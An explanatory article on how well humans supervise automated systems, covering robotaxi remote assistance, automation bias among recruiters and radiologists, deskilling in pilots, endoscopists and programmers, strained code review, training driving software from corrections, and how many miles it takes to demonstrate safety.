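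### Whether the cars need less help than before

Remote assistance could stay useful for a long time if the cars needed it less and less. Waymo told Markey that software improvements had "materially reduced" the rate of requests per mile, but it gave no figures. The claim is plausible, since engineers can study each request and teach the software to handle similar ones, but Waymo also has an interest in investors and regulators believing it.

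In 2022, about 90 per cent of Motional's remote interactions were about getting past unusual stationary obstacles, and by 2026 that had fallen to about 6 per cent. These percentages don't show how much the total number of requests changed. Suppose there were once 100 requests per 1,000 miles, 90 of them about obstacles. If the other ten stayed the same, the total is now about 11. But if obstacle requests stayed at 90 and the rest of the change came from requests about new problems, the total is now 1,500. The first case is much more likely.

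Staff numbers could offer an indirect check. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a June recall notice, covers up to 3,871 units of Waymo's fifth-generation software, compared with 3,067 in the school-bus recall six months earlier. If Waymo still had about 70 agents on duty and each car drove as far as before, the agent time available per mile would have fallen by about a fifth. Waymo has not published a newer agent count, and in March it declined to give San Francisco's supervisors the ratio of remote operators to cars.

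A proper answer would need quarterly figures for requests per mile, broken down by type of request, city and kind of road. Without the breakdown, expansion could hide progress, because a company that moves into a snowy city may need more help per mile overall even though its software has improved everywhere else. The figures should also show how often a person answered before the car had solved the problem, how often the answer changed what the car did, and how long the car stood still.

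California already collects some of this data. Companies report stoppages of two minutes or more to the state but claim confidentiality for the details. Waymo made an exception when it voluntarily released its figures for the blackout. SFMTA wants the number, length and location of stoppages made public. Waymo objects that a stoppage count can include cars that would have moved without help, and that only expert review can identify them. That limits what a single figure can show, but if the definition stayed the same, a steady fall in stoppages per mile would still be good evidence that the cars need less help.

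Fewer requests are not always an improvement, because a company can reduce them by setting its cars to seek help less readily. That change is probably right for dark traffic lights, which Waymo's cars already handled well. If Waymo did the same for school buses, help per mile would fall, but violations might rise. Companies therefore need to report requests alongside errors, including errors that don't end in a crash.

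As software improves, remote helpers can stay in practice more easily than drivers, whose cars rarely need correcting. A company can give each agent more cars, so that each handles as many requests as before. But this can leave too few agents for an emergency. If the 3,000 cars in the staffing example each asked for help only once in ten hours, they would keep two or three agents busy on an ordinary day. A blackout that made 1,000 of them ask every five minutes would require about 100 agents.

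## Human review and loss of skill in medicine, flying and programming

A driver supervising software may have only seconds to catch an error, but people who check software in other jobs often have much longer. Pilots may have several minutes to detect a problem, find its cause and take manual control, according to the Macquarie University article *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025). A radiologist can go back to a scan, and a programmer can leave a difficult change until the next morning. Extra time removes the rush of a takeover, but reviewers often leave it unused, and the software's answer can sway them even when they have enough time. Lack of time may therefore not be the main reason that drivers miss errors.

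### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people check less carefully when the AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters and gave each 44 applications for a software job that needed strong maths. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew who was good enough to interview. Some recruiters worked alone. He randomly assigned the others an AI that was right about 75, 85 or almost 100 per cent of the time, and told them how accurate it was. They practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback, and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

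| Help | AI alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| Worse AI | 75% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| Better AI | 85% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Near-perfect AI | Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds |

The recruiters' figures cover the last 32 applications. They adjust for differences between recruiters and leave out 19 people who failed an attention check.

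The experiment gives only weak evidence for its best-known claim, that worse AI led to better decisions. The gap in accuracy was one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The gap was clearer, though still borderline, on a second score that also counted how confident the recruiters were. In Dell'Acqua's tables, recruiters with the better AI were slightly more accurate than those without any, though this difference could also be chance. The tables therefore don't support the stronger claim that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. That version appears in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins (2024) quotes in *Human-AI collaboration*.

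A firmer finding is that the recruiters gained nothing measurable from the better AI's extra accuracy. They would have been right 85 per cent of the time, instead of 74, if they had accepted every recommendation. They rejected its advice on about 26 of every 100 applications. For the totals to add up, about 18 of those rejections must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one, while only about eight fixed an error.

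Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, and clicked on about as much information, although the paper's title suggests that they had stopped trying. Recruiters with the worse AI spent ten seconds longer on each application. None of them were short of time. Dell'Acqua paid them for an hour, which allows about 80 seconds per application, and they used 20 or 30.

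Dell'Acqua also uses a mathematical model to explain why better AI might lead to worse decisions. The reviewer can accept the AI's answer without effort, or make the effort to check it and be certain of finding the right answer. If the effort of checking is a tenth of the value of a right answer, the reviewer should check only when the AI has more than a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. The reviewer makes no mistakes with useless AI, because they check everything, or with perfect AI, because nothing needs checking. With AI between these extremes, the reviewer accepts answers that seem unlikely to be wrong, and a few of them are wrong.

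This model expresses the "sensible allocation of effort" explanation for inattentive drivers as a formula. It shows that a rational reviewer could let more errors through as the software improves. But it assumes that checking always gives the right answer, and recruiters working alone were right only 72 per cent of the time. When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, less checking can improve the result.

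Leaving aside the near-perfect AI, which Dell'Acqua considered unrealistic, the better AI with no recruiter was the most accurate option, so the experiment doesn't justify choosing worse AI on purpose either. A company might still want a recruiter for other reasons, for instance because applicants learn to write CVs that fool the software.

### Comparing pairs with the better partner

Many other experiments have found that a person and AI together do worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, the combination did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the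 two did better alone (g = −0.23).

The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both of them (0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). One team ran the same experiment on different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
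| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. The human made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems the team studied.

A reviewer who improves accuracy today may reduce it once the software is better at the task, even if the reviewer's own skill hasn't declined. But these experiments measured average performance, while a safety driver is there to prevent rare and serious errors. A reviewer who lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they stop the worst mistakes.

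Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison with 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, code or images. Almost none of these papers were in the earlier set, but pairs again did better than people alone (0.53) and worse than the better partner (−0.35). The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* points out that popular AI benchmarks have the opposite gap, because they test the AI without a human partner.

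AI agents chose the papers for the 2026 analysis and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain.

Pairs in the newer experiments did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This could mean dividing the work is better than having one partner review the other, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these comparisons can't establish cause and effect. They also say their estimates don't measure how working with AI affects people's skills over time.

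### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Besides rejecting too much good advice, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did, reviewers can accept too much bad advice, which is a form of automation bias. Five radiology societies warn about this in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. They note that recent studies cast doubt on the hope that a human reader and an AI tool will catch each other's errors.

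*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the clearest experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and showed them a suggested rating for each. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

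| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The miss rate was therefore about 80 per cent for the least experienced readers and still 55 per cent for the most experienced. These figures may be different in a hospital. A wrong rating in the experiment would not harm a patient, so readers may take more care at work. But a real product would probably make fewer errors, and readers might trust it even more.

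*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment on false alarms. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called these scans normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With only 30 readings per group, the exact differences are uncertain, but in both experiments the least experienced readers were the easiest to mislead.

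People defer to other people as well. Two readers check each mammogram in UK breast screening. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that they agree more often when the first reader is more experienced than the second, and less often when the second is more experienced. The researchers found no harm to the service overall.

One remedy for both kinds of deference is to have the reviewer record an opinion before seeing anyone else's. It works best where the reviewer would have examined the whole scan anyway. If a hospital bought the software to save reading time, an independent first look would use up much of the time saved. Drivers supervising a car can't do this, because the car acts on the software's decision immediately.

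### Three problems with skill

If experience protects reviewers from wrong suggestions, it matters whether working with AI reduces their skill. People often use "deskilling" for three different problems.

| Problem | How to recognise it | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill | With enough time, the person does worse unaided than they used to | Regular practice without the software |
| Never gaining it | People who trained with the software do worse unaided than people who trained without it | Learning to do the work before handing it over |
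| No time to use it | The person does well in an unhurried test but misses errors at work | Less work for each reviewer |

A remedy for one of these problems can be useless for another. Extra practice won't help an expert who has 30 seconds for a ten-minute job. Someone who never learned to recognize errors will still miss them with a lighter workload.

### What pilots forget

Pilots provide some of the most detailed evidence on lost skills. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their ability to control the aircraft by hand and scan the instruments was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising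 that an instrument had failed.

This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected operators to lose their feel for the controls early. It also suggests that a short session of hand-flying is the wrong remedy for a pilot who can still fly smoothly but has lost track of where the aircraft is.

Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on the thinking tasks. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots may keep these skills if they stay engaged in supervising the automation. But the study had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so the researchers couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost. Pilots who were already weaker at navigation might also let their minds wander more.

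If drivers lose skills the way pilots do, someone who has relied on supervised driving for years might still steer and brake well but be slow to predict what a cyclist will do. A drive round an empty car park wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025).

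The team looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months afterwards. The uncertainty interval for this drop of 6 percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5.

The study's main weakness is its before-and-after design. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, more often male and more often sedated, and the reasons for their examinations differed. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31 per cent lower. But they couldn't adjust for differences they hadn't recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.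 The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that the study also covered only one AI system and only very experienced doctors.

The 19 doctors had worked for an average of 27.6 years and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, which makes a real loss of skill harder to believe. They are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like in three months, especially as they still worked without AI on some days. They may instead have got used to waiting for a marker on the screen. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* says it is still uncertain whether the drop reflects changes in focus or in where doctors look. If it does, reminding doctors to search actively might work better than retraining them.

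The harm to patients is also unclear. Doctors found 0.063 advanced adenomas per examination after AI was introduced, compared with 0.062 before, and found cancer in eight patients, compared with six before. They may have missed mainly the less dangerous growths, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

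| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' detection rate hardly changed. A fall in odds as large as the Polish one would have taken it to about 21 per cent, below the trial's uncertainty range, which starts at about 23 per cent. Less experienced doctors found more polyps while using AI. Their rate afterwards was still higher than at the start, but the gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the mix of patients and other factors, so there is no clear sign that they learned from the AI.

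The two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors might have missed growths under 5 millimetres, which the Norwegian measure excludes. They also switched back and forth between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians stopped using it and may have gone back to their old habits. Like the Polish study, the Norwegian trial had no comparison group, and three of its seven inexperienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. Together, the studies make a large and lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors unlikely, at least within the first year.

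### How little is known about drivers

Nobody appears to have tested the same people's manual driving before and after years of supervising automated driving. The field trials with owners and volunteers lasted weeks and measured attention more than skill.

In the simulator study that Downes reports, people whose car was driving itself rated their awareness higher than people driving by hand did, but they took longer to react to hazards. The slower reactions reflect poor attention at the time, which might improve as soon as they took the wheel. Still, the mismatch between their ratings and their reactions suggests that drivers would be bad at noticing their own loss of skill. The study is part of a larger Australian project on how automation affects skills in several kinds of safety-critical work.

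Pilots retrain and practise in simulators when airlines introduce new automation, but drivers don't have to do either. To find out whether drivers need such training, researchers could test new owners of cars with supervised driving on hazard perception and manual control, then repeat the test two or three years later. They would also have to test owners of the same model who seldom use supervised driving, since ageing and changes to roads could also affect the results.

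A teenager who learns in a car that does most of the driving may never develop the skill that an adult with 20 years of practice already has. Before-and-after tests would miss this problem, because the teenager has no earlier skill to lose.

### Programmers who learn with AI

Programming offers better evidence on skills people never gain. In an experiment that the AI company Anthropic published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete a task with a code library that was new to them. They let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant, then gave everyone a quiz on the library to complete without AI.

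Programmers who used an AI assistant for a coding task averaged 50 per cent on a later quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those who worked by hand. The assistant's users finished the task only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most.

How people used the assistant seemed to affect their quiz scores. Those who mainly asked it to explain ideas did well, while those who let it write everything did badly. These groups were small and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have been the ones who asked for explanations. The overall gap between people with and without the assistant is convincing because they were randomly assigned. But the quiz came right after a short task, so it can't show whether the AI users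 would have caught up after a few weeks with the library.

An employer could have newcomers write and debug some code by hand before they delegate coding to an AI, or require them to explain what the AI has written. Both slow down the work, so employers who judge newcomers by output will be tempted to skip these steps.

### Review that can't keep up

Experienced programmers may know how to find a fault but have too little time to look. Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague can check before they are merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

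The company reached its goal after ten months. By then, it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and it had labelled about 90 per cent of them as AI-authored. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
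| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests with no human review grew faster than their percentage. In early 2025, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review.

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This is what one would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful work and approved the rest without careful review. It doesn't prove neglect, because a reviewer can read a pull request carefully and still approve it without comment.

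He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or human review may never have caught many serious faults. These measures also miss security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain, so some damage may take longer to appear. Review spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues, so doing less of it could leave fewer people able to judge later changes.

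One company that was unusually keen on AI can't represent the whole industry, but research on other projects describes similar pressure. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people made with AI in open-source projects closed without an explicit review, and that 67.5 per cent came from people who didn't own the code they were changing. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that AI-generated code went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of human review than human-written code. AI-written changes are therefore more numerous and may take more work to review.

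Some programmers cope by checking fewer individual steps. In February 2026, Anthropic published data on people who use Claude Code, a programming agent that can ask for permission before it acts. New users let it act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for new users.

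This looks healthier than the habits of drivers who look away for longer as the weeks pass. Experienced users may have learned which actions need watching. But someone who no longer approves each step has to interrupt to stop a bad one, so some of the extra interruptions probably replace refusals. The data don't show how many errors either group let through, so it's unclear whether experienced users supervise better or only differently. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

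Unlike a driving decision, a code change can usually wait for review. A company with too few reviewers can limit how many changes enter the queue, or save human review for the risky ones, such as changes to payments or passwords. Somebody still has to decide which changes are risky. If the company leaves that to AI as well, the AI may overlook the same problems when it sorts the changes as it did when it wrote them.

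## What the software learns from being corrected

A driver who corrects the software prevents one mistake, but a recording of the correction can help engineers make that mistake rarer in every car. The loop has five steps:

1. The software makes a mistake, such as failing to slow down for a lorry moving into the lane.
2. The driver brakes.
3. The car saves what its sensors detected, what the software planned and what the driver did.
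4. A person or another program labels the recording with what went wrong, or with what the car should have done.
5. Engineers retrain the software on many such recordings, test it and send it to the fleet.

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third step in production cars in three Chinese cities. Each time a driver or safety tester took over, the car saved the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after. After discarding faulty recordings, the team had 11,162 takeovers for the software to learn from. In the raw recordings, 35.8 per cent of takeovers were mainly about navigation, 33.5 per cent about lane changes and 22.3 per cent about avoiding obstacles, so many corrections teach the software which turn to take rather than how to avoid a crash.

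### What Tesla and Waymo have published

Tesla trains its software largely on data from its customers' cars. Ashok Elluswamy, its vice-president of AI, described the company's methods in a conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). According to EVBase's *Tesla unveils advanced AI and simulation tools to accelerate full self driving*, the fleet produces 500 years of driving data every day. That is more than four million hours, far more than people could watch, so automatic triggers pick out rare events. Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6*, a copy of Tesla's release notes, credits better handling of complicated traffic lights to reinforcement learning on hard examples from the fleet. In reinforcement learning, the software tries actions, and the training process rewards those that turn out well.

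Tesla also asks drivers to label their corrections. Since late April 2026, a driver who takes over from Full Self-Driving has had to choose "Preference", "Discomfort", "Navigation" or "Critical", or record a voice note. Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’* reports that the prompt stays on the screen until the driver responds. It appears just after a takeover, when the driver most needs to watch the road. Some drivers say they tap any option to dismiss it.

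Waymo's cars have no driver to correct them, so the company uses software to find their mistakes. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a program called the Critic, which searches records of driverless trips for poor driving. Waymo generates better alternatives and uses them to train the driving software. It then tests the result in simulation and releases it only after a safety review. The company once relied heavily on recordings of people driving, but it now has far more driverless miles than recorded human ones.

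Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that without a good critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". That risk remains even with a good critic, because Waymo builds its driving software, simulator and Critic from the same underlying model, so all three may share blind spots. Feedback from riders and local communities provides an outside check, though mostly on problems people can notice.

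### Why copying good driving is not enough

The simplest way to train driving software is imitation learning, in which the software copies recordings of good drivers. But good drivers rarely get into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get out of it. If the software lets the car drift half a metre towards the kerb, it has little to copy, because a careful driver would seldom have been there. Its next decision is then more likely to be wrong and may take the car even closer to the kerb.

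Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how quickly such mistakes can add up. Suppose a trip involves T decisions, and the software gets a share ε of them wrong in the situations that a good driver meets. In the worst case, the first wrong decision takes the car somewhere unfamiliar, and every later decision is wrong too. There are T chances to make that first mistake, and each can lead to as many as T mistakes, so the expected total can reach:

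T × ε × T = T²ε

Doubling the length of the trip can therefore quadruple the number of mistakes. Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. An expert drives, and the engineers record each situation and what the expert did.
2. They train the software to copy the expert.
3. The software drives, and they record the situations it gets into.
4. The expert states what the right action would have been in each of those situations.
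5. The engineers add these answers to all the earlier data and retrain the software.
6. They repeat steps 3 to 5 many times and keep the version that performs best in a separate test.

The expert now labels situations the software itself gets into, including the half-metre drift. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. With DAgger, the expected extra cost is at most about uTε plus a constant, so this limit grows in proportion to the length of the trip.

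The table compares the two limits for software that makes five decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong. It counts each bad decision as 1, sets u to 5 and leaves out the constant.

| Length of trip | Decisions (T) | Limit with plain imitation (T²ε) | Limit with DAgger (uTε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 300 | 9 | 0.15 |
| 2 minutes | 600 | 36 | 0.3 |
| 4 minutes | 1,200 | 144 | 0.6 |

These are upper limits, and real software may do much better. The comparison also makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because its ε is the error rate in situations the software gets itself into, which are likely to be harder than those a good driver gets into.

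Ross and colleagues tested the idea on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a track floating in space. With plain imitation, more training laps did not help, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of training, and after 15 it never did. In a second game, software trained by plain imitation often got Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and the software had never learned what to do next to it.

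DAgger's guarantee rests on assumptions that are harder to satisfy on a road:

- The expert can recover quickly from the software's mistakes. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the trip, u is about as large as T and the advantage disappears. The game put a fallen kart back on the track, but nobody can undo a collision.
- The expert labels every situation the software gets into. The guarantee compares the software with this expert, so it is only as good as the expert's own driving.
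- Some version of the software can copy the expert well in all the situations collected.
- The training problem is strongly convex, which means it has a single best solution that training can reliably approach. Large neural networks generally don't have this property.
- The engineers can run enough rounds. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to u times T.

### What corrections leave out

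*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that DAgger's expert effectively judges each of the software's actions and supplies a better one where needed. A supervising driver, by contrast, acts only when taking over. Otherwise, the driver may agree with the software, tolerate it or not be looking, and the recording is the same in all three cases.

| What happened | How it enters the record | What the software may learn |
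|---|---|---|
| The driver missed an error that did no harm | As normal driving | That the error was acceptable |
| The driver took over from a sound plan | As an error | To avoid a good manoeuvre |
| The driver corrected a real error too late | As the right response | To react late |
| The driver gave the wrong reason | As a labelled example | The wrong lesson |

Missed errors are the hardest of these to fix, because no correction marks when they happened. Tesla may also be discouraging some corrections. According to Tessie's copy of the release notes, drivers can now see how far they have travelled without an intervention. A driver who wants to increase that distance might let a small mistake pass, and the engineers would lose an example.

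Wrong answers from remote helpers can do similar damage. In Austin, a remote agent wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus's signals were off. A company that used such answers as training labels without checking them would teach its software to pass school buses with their signals on. There is no evidence that Waymo did this.

Engineers could find some of the missed errors by reviewing random stretches of driving in which nobody intervened. Unlike the driver, reviewers would have time to replay each moment. But a random sample is unlikely to contain an error that happens once in a million miles.

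### Learning from late corrections

Ren and colleagues tried to remove late and unnecessary corrections from their training data. For each moment in the six seconds before a takeover, they created alternatives to the path the car had followed. In some, the driver's correction began 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. Others were variations on the software's plans, in case the takeover had been unnecessary.

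They then trained a second model to score the alternatives. It learned to give higher scores to paths close to good driving and lower scores to those that had led to a takeover. An alternative replaced the recorded path in the training data if it scored clearly higher, which happened in about a third of cases.

The team tested the results in 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from takeovers not used in training. The deployed software succeeded in 70.87 per cent of them. Training it to copy the recorded driving raised this to 75.30 per cent, and training it on the refined data raised it to 81.60 per cent. Failures fell from 171 to 145 and then to 108. So even imperfect corrections are useful, and more than half of the improvement came from refining them.

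The gain may be smaller on the road. In the simulation, other vehicles repeated their recorded movements whatever the test car did, and Waymo argues that a test is insufficient if traffic ignores the car. The result also depended heavily on the settings. When the team used three earlier versions of each correction instead of five, success was only about 76 per cent. The team compared these settings on the same scenes it used to test the final method, so the best result may be partly due to luck.

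### Why the last errors are harder to find

Each round of training removes the errors that have the most examples. An error that happens once in 1,000 miles appears about 10,000 times in ten million miles of driving, while one that happens once in ten million miles appears about once. Large fleets encounter more of these rare errors. Electrek reports that Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with Full Self-Driving, enough for about 1,000 examples of the rarer error. But engineers can use an example only if a driver or an automatic trigger flagged it.

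Corrections also become a poorer guide to errors as the software improves. Suppose that in a million miles, drivers take over 1,000 times because of a dangerous error and 2,000 times for other reasons, such as impatience. Dangerous errors then cause one takeover in three. If better software cuts those 1,000 takeovers to 100 and the other 2,000 still happen, dangerous errors cause only one in 21. Drivers may also miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

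Waymo argues that supervision can even hide new situations, because people "unconsciously smooth over" them. A driver who slows down early for a confusing junction never finds out what the software would have done. The argument is sound, although Waymo has a commercial interest in it because it competes with a company that relies on supervised miles.

### How many miles would prove that a car is safe

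Rare errors are also hard to count. If a car drives n miles without a failure, its true failure rate could still be above zero. Let p be the chance of a failure in any one mile. The chance of n clean miles in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = 3.00 and p = 3/n

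By the rule of three, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n per mile after n miles without a failure.

The US had 1.10 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. To show that a car's rate is no higher, a company would need about 273 million miles without a death. A single death would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and the required distance to about 430 million miles. Human drivers may also be getting safer. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, the company would need 303 million miles without a death, though one quarter may not represent the year.

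The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), published by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Kalra and Paddock concluded that demonstrating safety through test driving would take millions or even billions of miles. They calculated that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a death rate no higher than the 2013 rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

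Fleets have grown a lot since then. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, so they could cover 273 million miles in about 16 months. Waymo has now passed 200 million driverless miles. A company that had driven that far without a death could claim a death rate below 1.5 per 100 million miles, but that limit is still too high to show that its cars match the average driver.

Measuring the rate is much harder than putting a limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would have to observe 96 deaths, over about 8.8 billion miles, to estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent. Waymo would need more than 40 years to drive that far at its present pace. If the cars were ten times safer than people, the estimate would take 88 billion miles, because deaths would be ten times rarer.

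The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same, but the training loop is meant to change it. If a company releases new software every eight weeks and its cars drive four million miles a week, each version drives 32 million miles. Even with no deaths, those miles show only that the version's death rate is below about 9.4 per 100 million miles, a limit more than eight times the national average. Earlier versions provide some evidence about the new one, but an update can also introduce errors, as when some Waymo cars began to pass school buses after a software change.

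A company can have good evidence that its cars injure fewer people long before it has good evidence that they kill fewer, because injuries are far more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock give a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' rate is no higher.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires a company to test light vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service. Even if a car drove 50,000 miles without a crash, its true rate could be as high as one crash per 17,000 miles or so. Human drivers had about one reported crash per 530,000 miles, according to RAND. California also requires a structured argument that the hardware,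 software and operations are safe, which is essential when the required mileage is so low.

Supervised miles can't fill the gap, because they measure the software and the driver together. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence for exemptions from vehicle rules, reports nearly 2 billion miles driven with Full Self-Driving in 2025. It also counts events that are more common than crashes, such as emergency braking, which activated 74 to 84 per cent less often than in manually driven Teslas. But a driver who takes over early can prevent these events too, so their rates also depend on both the software and the driver.

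### How disengagement counts mislead

The most widely quoted measure of progress is the miles a test car drives per disengagement. California has required companies to report disengagements since 2014, and the figures at first seemed to show steady improvement. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) describes Waymo's rise from 5,600 miles per disengagement to 11,000, and Claims Journal gives the company's 2019 figure as 13,219. Cruise, a rival owned mostly by General Motors, reported 12,221 that year.

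The two companies' similar figures may not measure the same thing because, as Robohub notes, teams report different things. One company might test on wide suburban roads while another tests in a crowded city centre. A cautious safety driver also takes over more often than a bold one, so a company could improve its figure by telling its drivers to wait longer, which would make the tests more dangerous.

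The count can even improve because drivers have become worse at catching errors, since it includes only the errors they catch. Suppose the software makes one dangerous error per 1,000 miles. If the driver misses 1 in 100, the company reports a disengagement about every 1,010 miles. If the driver starts to miss half, it reports one every 2,000 miles. The software then appears twice as good, although it hasn't changed and 50 times as many errors go uncorrected.

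A falling figure is also hard to interpret on its own. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, points out that Nuro's fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. The software may have got worse, but Nuro may also have moved to harder roads or told its operators to be more careful.

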